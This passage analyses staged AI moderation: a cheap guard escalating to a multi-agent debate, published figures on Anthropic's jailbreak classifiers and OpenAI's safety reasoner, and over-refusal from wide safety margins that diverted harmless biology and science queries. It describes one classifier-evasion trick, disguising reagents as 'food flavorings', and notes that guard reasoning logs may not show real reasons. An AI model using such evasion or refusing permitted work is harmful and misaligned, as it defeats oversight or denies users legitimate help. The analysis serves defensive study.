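Running Aetheria on a million requests would take 11.7 billion tokens. If a guard screens the requests first and sends only the doubtful 2% to the agents, the agents need 234 million. Screening also shortens the average delay. If the guard takes 2.3 seconds and the agents take 6.9, the average request waits about 2.4 seconds, although the doubtful ones wait 9.2.

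When few exchanges reach the second stage, the first stage becomes the main expense. In one of Anthropic's two-stage systems, the first classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing the first stage with something nearly free, such as a probe, can save more than making the second stage cheaper.

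The guard also removes most of the false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of the 1,000 attacks, and the rest of the 2% of requests it sends to the agents are harmless. The agents then receive 950 attacks and 19,050 harmless requests. For the table, suppose they still catch 85% of these attacks and wrongly flag 13% of the harmless requests.

| Per million requests | Agents read everything | Agents read 2% |
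|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 850 | 808 |
| False alarms | 132,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.6% | 24% |
| Tokens used by the agents | 11.7 billion | 234 million |

The 13% false-alarm rate is more plausible for requests that a guard has flagged than for ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests a guard flags resemble the hard ones in Aetheria's benchmark. The real rate could be higher if the guard and the agents tend to misclassify the same harmless pictures.

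The agents cannot catch an attack that the guard has let through. If the two stages miss attacks independently, their combined recall is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. Their errors probably overlap in practice, but this changes the result little, because combined recall can only range from 0.80, if the agents would have caught every attack the guard misses, to 0.85, if they would have missed them all.

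A guard with low recall does far more damage. Azure's filter rated about 95% of SIUO's cases safe. If it screened requests before a debate, the agents would see at most one in 20 of the cases where their reasoning should help most. The first stage therefore has to assess image and text together, even if crudely, and its threshold has to be low enough to send uncertain cases to the agents.

The guard can also block the most obvious attacks itself. If it blocks 300 of the 950 attacks outright and the agents catch 85% of the other 650, the service stops about 850 attacks in all, as many as if the agents had read every request. However, the guard will also block some harmless requests without the agents checking them.

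### What operators have published

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were separate models that checked the user's input and the protected model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

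When separate classifiers checked the request and the answer, an attacker could disguise the answer by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The answer then looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put cheaper checks in front of it.

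In the final system, a probe scores every exchange token by token. Scoring every token creates the same problem as FragGuard's maximum rule, since one false alarm anywhere can stop the whole answer. In training, the probe therefore averages its raw scores z over the last 16 tokens,

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16,

so an isolated spike has little effect. The training also gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. This lets it treat the harmless beginning of a conversation as harmless, even if the conversation later turns dangerous.

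If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Combining the probe with the classifier works because the two score exchanges differently. On about 7,000 attack exchanges, the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers did. Pairing the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, but this matters less when a flag only triggers a second check.

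The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
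| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system greatly reduces cost, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. There is little evidence that it is also the most robust system. Testing found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but at the rate found for two classifiers in sequence, that many attempts would be expected to find between one and two, so the result does not show an improvement.

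The refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. That figure covers all refusals, including any of real attacks, so the system would have refused at most 0.05% of traffic by mistake, though Anthropic describes the whole 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. Anthropic also calls it an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% published in 2025. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the older design.

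At these escalation rates, debate would use more tokens than in the example above. If Aetheria replaced the second stage and received 5.5% of a million requests, it would use 644 million tokens, and at 10% nearly 1.2 billion.

Anthropic's figures also do not apply directly to multimodal moderation. Its classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Aetheria also covers bias and hate, where the line between harmful and acceptable content is much less clear. Cunningham and colleagues do not mention image inputs.

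OpenAI does use a staged system that covers images, but has published less about it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small classifiers with high recall first pick out content about subjects such as biology and self-harm. A reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges that content against a written policy. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. Checking these outputs is a different task from detecting a harmful request hidden in a user's upload.

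In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing. OpenAI does not report a refusal rate or recall. It sometimes runs this check while the model is answering, so that the user does not have to wait, and steps in if the check finds a problem. A debate could run the same way, but the user might read a harmful answer before the debate ended.

None of these systems uses debate between agents. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform its open reasoning guard models, so more reasoning is not always the better use of money.

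### When an operator accepts more false alarms

The right number of false alarms depends on what each one costs. If a false alarm costs c and a missed attack costs m, flagging a request is worthwhile when the probability p that it is harmful satisfies

p > c / (c + m).

If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth flagging any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. A service can make false alarms less harmful by responding to flagged requests with something milder than a refusal. If that makes a false alarm a fifth as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.02%, and the service can justify flagging many more requests.

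Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and because Anthropic intended to divert many of the flagged requests.

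Anthropic deliberately blocks some mostly harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with a margin that covered almost all biology queries, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous material but does not report its recall, so it is unclear whether the change let more attacks through.

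Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model had fewer false positives on cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but that a wide safety margin still blocked some harmless uses in September.

An average false-alarm rate can hide higher rates for particular users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% with its safeguards on. If the test counted every diverted question as wrong, the safeguards diverted about 40% of the questions. A multimodal detector could similarly flag many harmless medical photographs or pictures of news events, so an operator should measure false alarms separately for each kind of traffic.

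### The debate as a record for appeals and audits

He and colleagues suggest using Aetheria for high-stakes audits and user appeals, not as a first filter. People now review these cases and often need minutes for each, so seven seconds is a short wait for an appeal. An appeals queue may also contain a much larger share of harmful items than ordinary traffic, which would bring precision closer to the benchmark figure.

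The written debate gives a human reviewer specific claims to check. If the service has kept the picture, the reviewer can check whether its description is accurate. For example, if the Strict Debater objects that the picture shows bleach beside another cleaning product, the reviewer can look at the product labels. A single guard that writes out its reasoning also gives the reviewer claims to check, but a guard that returns only a label or a score does not.

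The record may not show the real reasons for a verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its open guards warns that their written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy they were given. A debate does not remove this risk. In Debate with Images, the judge convicted more often when there were more accusers, although it was instructed to ignore their number. A judge influenced in this way could still cite credible evidence, and an auditor who read only its explanation would not notice the influence.

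There seems to be no published test of whether the log reflects the reasons for the verdict, in Aetheria or any other moderation debate. A fairly simple test would be to delete the argument that the Arbiter cites and ask for a new verdict, then do the same with an uncited argument of similar length. If the cited argument decided the case, deleting it should change the verdict much more often than deleting the uncited one. Researchers could also give human reviewers the log in some appeals and only the content in others, and compare how often they decide correctly, because a persuasive log for a wrong verdict might make them less accurate.

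In a two-stage system, the logs also record debates only for the requests that reached the agents. In the example with a million requests, the guard clears 980,000 without a debate, including 50 attacks. Checking a random sample of these would not help much, since a sample of 10,000 would contain, on average, about half an attack. An operator who wants to know what the guard misses has to send it known attacks, as Anthropic does by paying people to try to break its classifiers.
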